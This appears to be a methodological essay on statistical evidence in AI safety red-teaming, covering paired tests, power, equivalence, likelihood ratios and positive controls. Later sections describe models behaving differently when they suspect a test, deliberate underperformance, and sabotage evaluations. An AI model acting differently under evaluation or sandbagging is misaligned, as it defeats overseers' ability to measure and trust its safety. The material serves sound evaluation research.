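Unpaired tests still appear in red-teaming research. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) audited six jailbreak defences on six open-weight models. For most defences, they ran the same 100 prompts with and without the defence but, as they state, compared the totals with unpaired chi-squared tests. In the most striking case, a defence made Phi-4 easier to break, with successful attacks rising from 24 to 38 out of 100 (p ≈ 0.03).

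The same totals could come from very different paired results. The exact paired p-value would be 0.0001 if all 24 original breaks remained and the defence added 14, but about 0.1 if the defence stopped all 24 and let 38 others through. Prompts that break a model once often do so again, so the paired p-value is probably below 0.03 and the evidence is probably stronger than the audit reported. Pratap and colleagues say they have released their records, which would let anyone run the paired test.

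### Power

Power depends on the true break rates, so anyone who calculates it has to assume what they are. Kaur assumes that the old model breaks on 1% of prompts and the new one on 0.5%, and simulated 8,000 comparisons for each benchmark size at a 5% significance level:

| Prompts | Benchmark of that size | Power to detect the halving |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | XSTest | 14.9% |
| 400 | HarmBench | 18.7% |
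| 520 | AdvBench | 22.6% |
| 2,100 | SafetyBench (Chinese subset) | 59.3% |

A test with 520 prompts would miss a real halving of the break rate more than three times in four. Detecting it with 80% power takes 3,679 prompts per system if the test looks only for an improvement (a one-sided test), and 4,670 if it looks for a difference in either direction. Kaur describes the assumed break rates as defensible rather than authoritative, because developers have published few real ones. The benchmark names indicate only test size, since XSTest's 250 prompts are safe requests that measure excessive refusal. Smaller tests are enough when breaks are more common, and at a break rate of 8%, four of the eight benchmarks in the study have adequate power.

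These sample sizes assume that each model is tested on a separate set of prompts. Pairing, which means testing both models on the same prompts, can reduce them. If every prompt that breaks the new model also breaks the old one, an exact two-sided test needs about 1,600 prompts for 80% power. If whether a prompt breaks one model is unrelated to whether it breaks the other, pairing has almost no effect on the number of prompts needed.

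The exact test in the running example has little power to detect even the largest possible improvement. Suppose the old model's true rate is 0.77% and the new model's is 0%. The result would be significant only if the old model broke on six or more of the 520 prompts, which would happen about 21% of the time.

### When there is no significant difference

With so little power, a p-value of 0.125 is poor evidence that the two models are equally safe, because a result like this would be common even if the new model were much safer. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) notes that a non-significant result is consistent both with equivalence and with a test that was too small.

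To claim that two systems are equally safe, a developer needs an equivalence test, which reverses the burden of proof. They first declare a margin Δ, the largest difference they would call negligible. The null hypothesis is then that the true difference is at least that large:

|break rate of new − break rate of old| ≥ Δ

The usual method is to run two one-sided tests. The null hypothesis of one is that the new model is worse by Δ or more, and that of the other is that it is better by Δ or more. If both tests reject at the 5% level, the developer can claim equivalence. This is the same as checking that a 90% interval for the difference lies between −Δ and +Δ. *Multiple testing* (2026) explains that running two tests doesn't raise the false-alarm rate, because at most one of the two null hypotheses can be true.

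A non-inferiority test checks only whether the new model is worse by less than Δ. This is usually the right test for safety, since it isn't a problem if the new model is harder to break. In the running example, the new model's true rate is at most 0.57% with 95% confidence, so it can't exceed the old model's rate by more than 0.57 points. The clean result would therefore establish non-inferiority for any margin of 0.57 points or more that the developer had set in advance, though it does not prove an improvement.

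*SafeStart* (Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues, 2026) applies all of these tests to a method of speeding up language models. Some models contain many "expert" subnetworks, and operators can make these models faster by running fewer experts for each word. The researchers sent 472 harmful requests to several such models with and without the speed-up and compared the results with exact McNemar tests. On one model, the speed-up raised one jailbreak's success rate from 46.6% to 65.0%. It turned 101 safe responses harmful, and the totals imply that it turned 14 harmful ones safe.

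The team then built a remedy that runs all the experts at the start of each response. To show that it worked, they had to show that any remaining difference in success rate was negligible, which they defined as within ±3 percentage points. Across the three affected models, the success rate with the remedy was 0.4 points above the original, with a 90% interval from −0.6 to 1.6. With a second automated judge, the rise was 1.5 points, with an interval from 0.2 to 2.8. By that judge's verdicts, the remedy probably leaves a small real increase, but one within the margin.

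They also tested the remedy on 889 new requests, with the analysis fixed beforehand. It met the criterion for non-inferiority on two models but not on the third, where the success rate rose by 2.6 points. That estimate is within the 3-point margin, but its uncertainty range extends past the margin.

The conclusion depends on the margin. Potraghloo and colleagues found that rerunning the unmodified models could change the success rate by up to 2.75 points, so their 3-point margin is only just above the noise in their test. They acknowledge that they set the margin after running the first two models. The same margin would be useless for rare breaks, because models with break rates of 0.1% and 2% would count as equivalent even though the second breaks twenty times as often.

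Some researchers avoid choosing a margin. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of what language models can report about their own computation, gives the smallest margin that its data would pass and says this removes the researchers' choice. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports similar figures but interprets them more cautiously, as "exclusion bounds" that rule out larger effects without establishing equivalence. The cautious reading is better because any dataset passes if the margin is wide enough. If the smallest passing margin is larger than a difference that would matter, the result is inconclusive.

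### Small differences in large tests

In a large enough test, almost any difference becomes statistically significant. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, scored 60,112 responses from six models to measure how safety benchmark results change when software breaks a model's work into steps or divides it among several agents. Two of the three set-ups lowered measured safety by 0.8 percentage points on average. Both effects were significant but equivalent to no change under the study's preregistered ±2-point margin. The third set-up lowered measured safety by 7.3 points (95% interval 6.4 to 8.1), well outside the margin.

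An average can also hide large changes in individual models' scores. Under the third set-up, one model's score fell by 16.8 points and another's rose by 18.8 on a benchmark of how readily models flatter users. Equivalence on average therefore doesn't establish equivalence for any particular model.

The McNemar p-value doesn't depend on how many prompts broke neither model. If four prompts broke only model A and none broke only model B, the p-value is 0.125 whether the test had 520 prompts or 52,000. The difference in break rates, however, is 0.77 percentage points with 520 prompts and 0.0077 with 52,000.

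A report should therefore give the size of the difference and an interval for it. For paired results, Potraghloo and colleagues use an interval that Toshiro Tango proposed in 1998. In the running example, the break rate falls by 0.77 points, with a 95% interval from 0.03 to 1.96. The interval barely excludes zero, which is consistent with the asymptotic p-value of 0.046 because both rely on the same approximation. The improvement could be negligible, or it could be larger than the old model's observed break rate.

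### Many tests and one headline

Suppose the developer compares the two models separately on ten kinds of harm. If the models are equally safe on all of them, and each test has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. A developer who reports only the category with the best result would often be reporting a difference due to chance.

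The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) used McNemar tests to compare ten models on the same 1,445 prompts. Ten models make 45 pairs, so the paper required a p-value below 0.05/45, or 0.0011. The correction keeps the chance of any false alarm among the 45 comparisons at 5% or less.

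The Holm correction gives the same protection and misses fewer real differences. The tester sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the first with 0.05/*m*, where *m* is the number of tests, the second with 0.05/(*m* − 1), and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. Potraghloo and colleagues applied it to 21 tests covering seven models and three ways of presenting the requests. A less strict alternative controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the differences reported. It is better suited to helping a developer choose categories to investigate further than to supporting a public safety claim.

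Pratap and colleagues did not correct for multiple comparisons across their 30 combinations of model and defence. A Bonferroni threshold would be 0.0017, and the p-value of 0.03 for Phi-4 would not meet it. One of their improvements, a fall from 56% to 28% on another model, would meet it easily. The paired test might bring the Phi-4 result under the threshold, but the published p-value is weak support for an increase picked as the largest from 30 comparisons.

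A correction works only if readers know how many tests the developers ran. Developers can address this by preregistering, which means publishing their plan before collecting data. Kaur wants the plan to state the kinds of harm, the break rates the test should be able to detect, the sampling strategy and the decision criteria. There is some evidence from psychology that such commitments change what researchers report. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (Patra and Jha, 2026) describes a comparison in which the first hypothesis had a positive result in 96% of standard articles but only 44% of articles that journals had accepted based on the plan alone. Researchers may choose riskier hypotheses for that format, so selective reporting may not explain the whole gap.

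Gringras calls registration "virtually non-existent" in AI safety evaluation. The scaffolding study shows that researchers can openly change a registered plan. Gringras realised that one set of registered questions didn't measure a safety property, published an addendum with a replacement benchmark, and reported results on the original questions separately as a control.

### What a p-value is worth as evidence

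Significance tests limit how often developers report improvements that don't exist. If 100 developers test patches that do nothing, about five at most will get a significant result at the 5% level, provided they follow their test plans and don't keep checking the data until the p-value drops. The tests don't require a prior probability that a patch works, so a developer and a regulator who disagree about how safe a model is likely to be can still agree on a test beforehand and accept its result.

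The American Statistical Association's 2021 *ASA President's Task Force Statement on Statistical Significance and Replicability* defends p-values and significance tests as important tools. It says that thresholds are helpful when someone has to act, but that they should reflect the goals of the study and the consequences of a wrong decision. The 5% level is a convention, and a regulator who worries more about a false claim of improvement than about missing a real one could reasonably require 1%.

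The 5% level limits the share of useless patches that test as significant, not the share of announced improvements that are false. Suppose developers test 1,000 patches with 520 prompts each, and 100 of the patches halve the break rate from 1% to 0.5% while the other 900 do nothing. At Kaur's power of 22.6%, about 23 of the 100 effective patches will be significant, along with up to 45 of the 900 useless ones. About two-thirds of the announced improvements could therefore be false. With 80% power, the share would fall to 36%.

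The association's earlier statement, *The ASA Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016), is more critical. One of its six principles is that a p-value on its own "does not provide a good measure of evidence regarding a model or hypothesis". A p-value near 0.05 is only weak evidence against the null hypothesis, and a large p-value is not evidence for it, because many other hypotheses may fit the data as well or better. The two statements are compatible because a test can be a good rule for limiting false announcements without measuring how strongly a particular result supports a claim.

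A small p-value can also reflect a fault in the test. Potraghloo and colleagues found a significant rise of 6.6 points on one model using a McNemar test, which assumed that an automated judge's verdicts were correct. When they used human labels and counted only clearly harmful responses, the rise was 2.5 points, with a p-value of 0.088.

Even with perfect labels, the p-value of 0.125 in the running example is calculated by assuming that the two models are equally easy to break. Under that assumption, the probability that all four discordant prompts break only the old model is 1/16. If every discordant prompt were certain to break only the old model, that probability would be 1. Comparing the two probabilities matters for judging the evidence, but the p-value uses only the first.

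## Likelihood ratios and how much a clean result proves

The law of likelihood holds that data support hypothesis A over hypothesis B if they were more probable under A than under B, and that the ratio of the two probabilities measures how strong the support is. The philosopher Ian Hacking stated the law in 1965, and Royall later built an account of evidence on it.

In the running example, the probability that all four discordant prompts break only the old model is (1/2)^4 if the models are equally easy to break. Now suppose the new model breaks half as often, and that a break on one model has no bearing on the other. Then about two in three of the prompts that break just one model will break the old one, and the probability of the result is (2/3)^4, or about 0.198. The likelihood ratio is

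(2/3)^4 / (1/2)^4 = (4/3)^4 ≈ 3.2

The result therefore favours "half as often" over "no difference" by 3.2 to 1. Other hypotheses fit better or worse:

| Hypothesis about the new model | Probability that all four fall on the old model | Ratio against "no difference" |
|---|---|---|
| Breaks twice as often | 1.2% | 0.2 |
| No difference | 6.25% | 1 |
| Breaks half as often | 19.8% | 3.2 |
| Breaks a tenth as often | 68.3% | 10.9 |
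| Never breaks | 100% | 16 |

The result's probability cannot exceed 1 under any hypothesis, so with these four prompts the likelihood ratio of any alternative to "no difference" is at most 16.

Likelihood ratios from independent results multiply. Taking their base-2 logarithms is often easier because this gives the evidence in bits, which add. One bit doubles the odds. The ratio of 3.2 is 1.7 bits and the ratio of 16 is 4 bits.

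### How strong is 16 to 1?

Dudbridge (2022), in *A scale of interpretation for likelihood ratios and Bayes factors*, compares several attempts to put such ratios into words. Royall's scale is based on an urn that holds either only black balls or equal numbers of black and white. Each time someone draws a black ball and puts it back, the ratio in favour of "all black" doubles. Royall considered three black balls in a row (a ratio of 8) fairly strong evidence and five in a row (a ratio of 32) strong evidence.

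If the rival hypothesis is that the new model never breaks, the four prompts in the example are like four black balls. A single white ball would rule out "all black" no matter how many black balls came before it. Similarly, one prompt that broke only the new model would lower the likelihood ratio for "never breaks" from 16 to zero, but the ratio for "half as often" only from 3.2 to 2.1.

A likelihood ratio of 16 is "strong" on Harold Jeffreys's scale but only "positive" on Kass and Raftery's. Dudbridge proposes counting in units of 3.73 instead, the smallest ratio that will move any weaker belief (a probability between 50% and 79%) to a stronger one. These units multiply, so 16 is about two units and 3.2 is not quite one.

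According to Vieland's *Measurement of Statistical Evidence* (2016), Hacking had come to doubt by 1972 that a given likelihood ratio represents the same strength of evidence in different applications. Vieland accepts the problem but thinks calibration can solve it. Until likelihood ratios are calibrated, a report should give the ratio and the two hypotheses it compares, without calling the evidence "strong" or "weak".

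### Hypotheses chosen to fit

A developer could pick the last row of the table after seeing the results because it fits best. Mayo objects to this in *Why the Law of Likelihood is bankrupt–as an account of evidence* (2014), a post on Mayo's blog, Error Statistics. Royall had given an extreme example, in which someone turns over the top card of a shuffled deck and finds the ace of diamonds. The likelihood ratio then favors a deck of 52 aces of diamonds over a normal deck by 52 to 1, and it would favor a matching trick deck just as strongly whatever card came up.

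Royall accepted that the card is strong evidence for the trick deck, but held that it is not strong enough to overcome what we already believe about decks of cards. The AI theorist Yudkowsky, in *Likelihood functions, p-values, and the replication crisis*, defends likelihoods in a similar way. If a particular sequence of 20 coin flips appears, the likelihood ratio favors a coin rigged to produce exactly that sequence over a fair coin by about a million to one. But there are about a million such sequences, so the prior odds against that particular rigging should be at least that high. Mayo replies that prior beliefs are the wrong place to fix the problem. She argues that when someone builds a hypothesis to fit the data, the data could never have counted against it, and that this is a fault in the test even if the hypothesis is plausible.

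In the running example, if four prompts each break only one of two equally safe models, a developer who named the old model as the weaker one beforehand will see a ratio of 16 in 6.25% of such tests. A developer who waits for the results and then names whichever model did worse will see it in 12.5%. The ratio is 16 in both cases, so readers can't tell from it which developer reported it.

Lew, in a comment on the Error Statistics post, answers that the law only compares hypotheses within one statistical model, which would exclude the trick deck. That doesn't help here, because "never breaks" and "half as often" are both break rates within the same model. It is safer to name the alternative before the test and to treat 16 as an upper limit on the evidence. "Half as often" is a reasonable choice, since Kaur notes that safety reports claim this improvement most often. Yudkowsky also wants papers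 to publish the raw data, so that readers can calculate the ratio for any hypothesis. Here that would take only four counts: the prompts that broke both models, neither, only the old one and only the new one.

### The evidential ceiling

A regulator may have only the new model's clean result. Kaur defines the evidential ceiling of a test as the largest factor by which one result can change the odds between an elevated risk and an acceptable one, for a given testing budget. Let *p* be the elevated break rate and *r* × *p* the acceptable one. Kaur mostly uses *r* = 0.5, so the acceptable rate is half the elevated one. The likelihood ratio for no breaks in *n* prompts is

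Λ₀ = [(1 − *p*) / (1 − *rp*)]^*n*

With 520 prompts and an elevated rate of 1%, Λ₀ is 0.073, so a clean result cuts the odds of elevated risk by a factor of 13.7, or 3.8 bits. With an elevated rate of 0.1%, Λ₀ is 0.77, so the odds fall by a factor of only 1.3, or 0.4 bits.

These figures are the upper limit on how much a test can reassure, because no result is more reassuring than zero breaks. Averaging the results or rescoring them on another scale can't raise that limit, since neither adds information about the model. But a stricter judge that also counts borderline responses changes the definition of a break, which raises *p*.

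Turning the formula round gives the number of clean prompts that a stated amount of evidence requires. To multiply the odds of elevated risk by τ or less, a tester needs

*n* ≥ ln τ / ln[(1 − *p*) / (1 − *rp*)] ≈ −ln τ / [*p*(1 − *r*)]

Kaur calculates these sample sizes for *r* = 0.5:

| Odds of elevated risk fall by | *p* = 1% | *p* = 0.1% | *p* = 0.01% | *p* = 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A factor of 2 | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
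| A factor of 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| A factor of 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

AdvBench's 520 prompts are enough for a tenfold change at a rate of 1%, and not enough for even a twofold change at 0.1%.

If a tester can afford at most *N* prompts, there is a break rate below which even a perfectly clean test will fall short:

*p*(min) ≈ −ln τ / [*N*(1 − *r*)]

With 100,000 prompts and a modest requirement of a twofold change, the boundary is about 0.0014%, or one break in 72,000 prompts. Kaur argues that if a danger is rarer than this, building a larger benchmark is pointless and the case for safety has to rest on other evidence. Kaur doesn't say that any particular danger, such as help with weapons, is that rare, because nobody has measured those rates well.

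The limit of 100,000 is an assumption, and a developer with ten times the budget could lower the boundary by a factor of ten. The judge may be the tighter constraint, because even one false positive per thousand responses would mean people had to read about 100 flagged responses before calling the result clean.

### A clean result against a single break

Kaur also asks how a clean result compares with a test that finds exactly one break. For 520 prompts and *r* = 0.5, the evidence is:

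| Elevated rate | Clean result | One break |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.8 bits for the acceptable rate | 2.8 bits for the acceptable rate |
| 0.5% | 1.9 bits for the acceptable rate | 0.9 bits for the acceptable rate |
| 0.1% | 0.4 bits for the acceptable rate | 0.6 bits for the elevated rate |
| 0.01% | 0.04 bits for the acceptable rate | 0.96 bits for the elevated rate |

Adding up the evidence prompt by prompt explains the reversal. A break is twice as probable at the elevated rate as at the acceptable one, so each break adds one bit of evidence for the elevated rate. Each harmless response adds a little for the acceptable rate, and the amount depends on how high the rates are. If the elevated rate is 1%, each harmless response adds 0.0073 bits. In a test with one break, the other 519 responses add 3.8 bits, and subtracting the break's one bit leaves 2.8 in favor of the acceptable rate. If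 the elevated rate is 0.1%, each harmless response adds only 0.0007 bits. All 519 together add less than 0.4 bits, which is less than the break's one bit, so the result favors the elevated rate.

Expected counts lead to the same conclusion. In 520 prompts, we would expect about five breaks at a rate of 1% and between two and three at 0.5%, so a single break fits the 0.5% rate better. We would expect about half a break at 0.1% and a quarter of a break at 0.05%, so a single break fits the 0.1% rate better.

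When the elevated rate is 1%, a clean result and a single break are evidence in the same direction. Kaur says so later in the paper, but describing the clean result as outweighing the break suggests that they point in opposite directions. With 520 prompts, a single break is no evidence either way when the elevated rate is about 0.27%, and a break and a clean result are equally strong evidence in opposite directions when it is about 0.13%. Both rates are inversely proportional to the number of prompts.

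The old model's 4 breaks favor a rate of 1% over 0.5% by 4 bits, while its 516 harmless responses favor 0.5% by 3.75 bits. The net evidence for 1% is a quarter of a bit, a likelihood ratio of about 1.2, so the test barely distinguishes between the two rates.

The calculation only compares two rates, so it doesn't imply that a developer should be pleased to find one break. A break that testers can reproduce is far stronger evidence on whether the model can produce a forbidden output at all. With a 1% chance that the finding is a false positive, the ratio is 100, or 6.6 bits, while a clean test for a rare danger provides almost no evidence on that question. Kaur warns against comparing the 6.6 bits with the clean result's 0.4 and concluding that a break is eighteen times as informative, because the two numbers measure evidence on different questions.

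### Attacks that separate safe models from unsafe ones

The same reasoning works for expert campaigns and automated attacks, as long as we treat the break rate as depending on the attack and the judge as well as the model. Kaur therefore writes *q*₁ for the probability that a procedure succeeds against an unsafe model and *q*₀ for the probability that it succeeds against a safe one. Each failed attack multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by (1 − *q*₁)/(1 − *q*₀). The procedure's discrimination is the size of this change in bits. An adaptive campaign counts as one trial.

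Kaur uses made-up rates to show how much this matters. The last column below applies the same rule to a successful campaign, where the ratio is *q*₁/*q*₀.

| Success against an unsafe model | Success against a safe model | Evidence for "safe" from one failed campaign | Evidence for "unsafe" from one successful campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 to 1 (3.17 bits) | 9 to 1 (3.17 bits) |
| 0.9 | 0.85 | 1.5 to 1 (0.58 bits) | 1.06 to 1 (0.08 bits) |
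| 0.9 | 0.9 | None | None |

All three attacks break unsafe models 90% of the time, so they would look equally good in a paper that reported only attack success rate. However, one failed campaign with the first attack gives more evidence of safety than five with the second, which total 2.92 bits. It gives about as much evidence as 4,400 clean prompts from a benchmark that compares rates of 0.1% and 0.05%. The third attack gives no evidence either way, because it breaks safe and unsafe models equally often.

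An attack can succeed against a safe model when the success criteria are too loose. For example, Chouldechova and colleagues found a request for tips on adult dating apps among "harmful" prompts, and a safe model may well answer it. A judge's false positives have the same effect. If the judge flags a tenth of harmless responses, an attack that gets one response per trial can't have a *q*₀ below about 0.1.

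Individual prompts differ in discrimination too. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, analysed how 192 models responded to eight safety benchmarks, including AdvBench. They borrowed a formula from educational testing:

P(safe response) = 1 / [1 + *e*^(−*a*(θ − *b*))]

Here θ is the model's overall level on the benchmark, *b* is the prompt's difficulty and *a* is how sharply the prompt separates models above that difficulty from models below it. The fitted values of *a* varied about tenfold within every benchmark. Prompts that nearly every model passes or nearly every model fails give little information about a model's level. On three of the benchmarks, a program chose about ten prompts for each model as the test went on, and these estimated the full score with 18% to 34% less error than ten random prompts.

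This is useful for a developer with a small budget, but Fonseca Rivera and colleagues acknowledge a limitation. Their short tests reproduce a benchmark's score, so they are only as good as the benchmark. Prompts that distinguish today's models from each other may not distinguish a safe future model from a dangerous one.

### Positive controls

To estimate *q*₁, testers need a positive control, a system they know is unsafe and attack in the same way. Suppose the developer sends the 520 prompts to a version of the new model without its safety training. If that version breaks on 400 of them, the prompts and the judge can clearly detect an unsafe model. If it breaks on three, the new model's clean result may reflect the prompts more than the model. CSET similarly suggests that a test of a model's guardrails should perhaps always include an unguarded version for comparison. According to Kaur,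 laboratories routinely build such models but almost never publish how often their attacks succeed against them.

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) reports 300 attempts with one kind of attack against an undefended model, which served as the control, and 300 against each of seven safeguards. The attack succeeded 74% of the time with no defence and 3% of the time with a separate guard model. Because the attack usually worked on the undefended model, we can attribute the 3% to a strong guard rather than a weak attack. Five of the six other safeguards left the success rate within the undefended model's 95% interval of 69% to 79%. The sixth lowered it to 65%, a small but statistically significant drop.

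A control tested with only a few campaigns gives an imprecise estimate of *q*₁. If the attack succeeds in nine out of ten campaigns against the control, the exact 95% interval for *q*₁ runs from 0.55 to almost 1. With a *q*₀ of 0.1, a failed campaign against the real target would provide 3.17 bits of evidence if *q*₁ is the measured 0.9, but only about 1 bit if it is 0.55.

The control also has to be unsafe in the way a released model is likely to be. Almost any attack will break a model that has no safeguards. A released model is more likely to have safeguards with a gap, and the same attack may work far less often against it. The attack's success rate on a defenceless control would then be too high for the released model, and a failed attack would look like stronger evidence of safety than it is.

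Estimating *q*₀ is harder because it takes a model known to be safe, and testers can't certify that a model has no weaknesses, even though they can plant one. Kaur suggests using an upper bound on *q*₀ instead, which can only understate the evidence from a failed attack. If *q*₀ could be as high as 0.3, a failure with *q*₁ = 0.9 provides 2.8 bits of evidence instead of 3.17. Testers can get a bound by attacking the best-defended model available. If that model has weaknesses of its own, they should raise the measured rate, making the bound more cautious.

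### A threshold from the costs of error

The required ratio τ doesn't have to be a convention like the 5% level. Let *C*(miss) be the loss from deploying an unsafe model and *C*(delay) the loss from holding back a safe one. Deploying has the lower expected loss when

P(unsafe) × *C*(miss) ≤ P(safe) × *C*(delay)

Dividing both sides by P(safe) × *C*(miss) gives the rule from the first section, that the odds of "unsafe" must be no higher than 1/*L*, where *L* is the loss ratio *C*(miss)/*C*(delay). Those odds are the prior odds multiplied by Λ₀. So the model can go out if

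Λ₀ ≤ τ = 1 / (*L* × prior odds of "unsafe")

A regulator who considers a missed danger 100 times as bad as a delay, and who starts at even odds, has a τ of 0.01, the last row of the sample-size table. This regulator needs 915 clean prompts if the elevated rate is 1%, 9,204 if it is 0.1% and 92,097 if it is 0.01%. The new model's 520 clean prompts are too few even at 1%, because their ratio of 0.073 is above τ. At that rate, 458 prompts would be enough if the regulator started at 10 to 1 in the model's favour, which makes τ 0.1, and about 1,700 would be needed if the regulator started at 50 to 1 against it.

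In the first section, a person with the same even odds and loss ratio deployed the same model after the same test. The difference is that "acceptable" meant a rate of 0.1% there and means 0.5% here.

### The choice of hypotheses

The clean result's 3.8 bits are therefore not a fixed property of 520 prompts. With an elevated rate of 1%, the evidence depends on what the tester compares it with:

| Acceptable rate | Ratio in favour of the acceptable rate | Bits |
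|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 13.7 | 3.8 |
| 0.1% | 110 | 6.8 |
| Never breaks | 186 | 7.5 |

A developer who wants an impressive number can choose the last row, because "never breaks" gives the largest possible ratio after a clean result. That makes it the best-fitting hypothesis that Mayo warns about.

Some of Kaur's conclusions still hold. If the elevated rate is 0.1%, even "never breaks" gets a ratio of only 1.7 from the 520 prompts, so the test is uninformative at that rate whatever the tester calls acceptable. Replacing "half the rate" with "never" only halves the rate below which 100,000 prompts are too few. Moving the hypotheses closer together has a larger effect. If the acceptable rate is nine-tenths of the elevated one, that boundary is five times as high as it is with "half the rate".

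It is also odd to combine a loss ratio of 100 with two rates that differ only by a factor of two. If harm is proportional to the number of breaks, a model with a rate of 0.5% does half as much harm as a model with a rate of 1%, so it is hard to see why releasing the first should be fine and releasing the second as bad as 100 needless delays. A regulator would do better to pick one rate at which release is acceptable and another at which it isn't, and to publish both before the test.

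### Tests that would miss the danger

Every ratio so far assumes that an unsafe model would break at the stated rate on these prompts. That assumption could be wrong, for instance if the prompts don't resemble real attacks. Kaur distinguishes behavioural safety (refusing particular wordings of a request) from structural safety (avoiding the harm however the request is worded). A model with only behavioural safety can pass a list of familiar prompts and fail on new ones.

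Even a small doubt of this sort limits what a clean result can show. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the test is blind, so that an unsafe model would pass it for certain. Otherwise an unsafe model breaks on 1% of prompts, and a safe model never breaks. The probability that an unsafe model passes all 520 prompts is then

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.0054 ≈ 0.105

The ratio in favour of safety falls from 186 to about 9.5, or from 7.5 bits to 3.3. More prompts of the same kind hardly help, because the ratio can't exceed 10 however many the tester runs. To raise that limit, the tester has to reduce the 10% by using a different kind of attack or a better control.

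A test can also fail to detect unsafe behaviour because the model recognises it as a test. Kaur notes that combining many tests doesn't solve this if the model adopts one strategy for everything it takes to be a test, because the results all depend on that one decision. There is some evidence that models behave more safely when they suspect a test. In *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark in which language models control robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes where its reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, and in 39% of the others. The other two open-weight models showed a gap in the same direction. If a positive control had acted unsafely at the 39% rate but the real target did so at the 24% rate, each safe episode would provide 0.4 bits of evidence, rather than 0.7, in favour of the model never acting unsafely.

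The comparison doesn't prove that suspicion made the model behave better. More blatant hazards may prompt both suspicion and caution, and in one episode the model wrote that it was probably in a test but carried out the dangerous instruction anyway. Experiments that manipulate awareness of being tested have had mixed results. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes one in which stated awareness had little effect on open-weight reasoning models, and another in which reasoning about being tested reduced covert misbehaviour.

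The effect can also go the other way. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, tested 37 open-weight models and found that describing a request as hypothetical lowered outright refusals by 5.8 percentage points. The framing had a significant effect in 21 of 140 comparisons on HarmBench, with compliance rising by as much as 30 points. They conclude that test results are an optimistic bound on how safely a model behaves in use. Their refusal figures only partly fit that conclusion, because a model that complies more readily when nothing appears to be at stake will look less safe in a test than it is in use.

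Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tried to detect models that act more cautiously during a test than they normally would. They told models to be as cautious as possible, either throughout the test or only on some prompts, and looked for improbable patterns, such as passing hard prompts but failing easy ones. A detector set to flag 10% of ordinary models flagged 90% of the runs in which a model was cautious only about its weakest category of harm. A flag is therefore nine times as likely from such a model as from an ordinary one, and no flag is nine times as likely from an ordinary model. When models were cautious throughout, the detector flagged only 35% of runs, but comparing each model with its own earlier results caught most of the rest. All these models were following an instruction, however, and a model that had learned to evade such checks could be much harder to catch.

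Some evaluators don't think a clean result is worth reporting if the model suspects it is being tested. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the test. Others publish the result and its limits. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants, and confirmed no case of it. Two of the models often refused to do some of the work. A model that refuses a task has no chance to sabotage it, so refused tasks shouldn't count towards *n*. To weigh the clean result, a reader would also need to know how often the same tests catch a model that does commit sabotage.

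### Whether red teaming can show that a danger is absent

CSET's view is that red teaming can prove a weakness exists but can't guarantee that none does. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) defend this view in more detail in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. They argue that a test sets a lower bound on what a model can do but never an upper bound, because there is no principled way to tell whether the testers drew out the model's full ability. Their main example is a benchmark of software flaws. GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the flaws of one type. When other researchers gave the same model better tools, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them with several attempts.

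Barnett and Thiergart allow one possible exception, for misuse by people. If testers are better than any attacker at finding dangerous uses, their failure to find any is informative. Testers could have this advantage if they can retrain the model or work with a version that has no safety training. The advantage disappears if someone steals the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that current evaluations meet this standard anyway. They make no exception for AI systems that act on their own, because a system might use abilities that no tester managed to draw out, or deliberately underperform in tests.

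Kaur replies that calling benchmarks nearly worthless is an overcorrection. Early drug researchers treated the absence of observed side effects in trials as proof of safety, and disasters such as thalidomide followed. Researchers kept running trials but learned to calculate how large a trial must be to support a given claim. Similarly, a developer who sees no breaks in 520 prompts can say that the result lowers the odds of a 1% break rate, relative to a 0.5% rate, by more than a factor of ten.

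The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different claims. Kaur's claim is about a rate under one procedure and one population of prompts. CSET, like Barnett and Thiergart, is concerned with whether any procedure could draw out the danger, and Kaur agrees that a clean result provides almost no evidence on that question.

They disagree about how useful the first kind of claim is. For common harms and ordinary attackers, Kaur has the better case. A product team can measure how often its attacks break a deliberately weakened model, which makes a later clean result real evidence that attackers of similar skill will seldom succeed. Barnett and Thiergart's example is harder to answer for rare and severe dangers. A test that succeeds on 5% of tasks against a capable model gives 0.07 bits of evidence for each failed task, and one that succeeds on 71% gives 1.8 bits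 (taking *q*₀ as zero). A positive control would have exposed the first test's weakness only if somebody had already known that the model was capable, and nobody knew that before the better tools arrived.

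## Bayesian estimates and Bayes factors

Each of these ratios compares two chosen rates, but a model's true break rate could be anything from 0 to 100%. A Bayesian analysis covers the whole range. The tester starts with a prior, which is a probability distribution over the possible rates, and updates it with the test's counts to get a posterior, the distribution after the test.

### Updating a break rate

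The usual prior for a break rate is a Beta distribution, the family of curves that Feng and colleagues use in SABER. Its height at a rate *p* is proportional to *p*^(*a* − 1) × (1 − *p*)^(*b* − 1), and the probability of *k* breaks in *n* prompts is proportional to *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*). Multiplying the two adds the exponents, so the posterior is another Beta distribution:

Beta(*a*, *b*) before the test → Beta(*a* + *k*, *b* + *n* − *k*) after it

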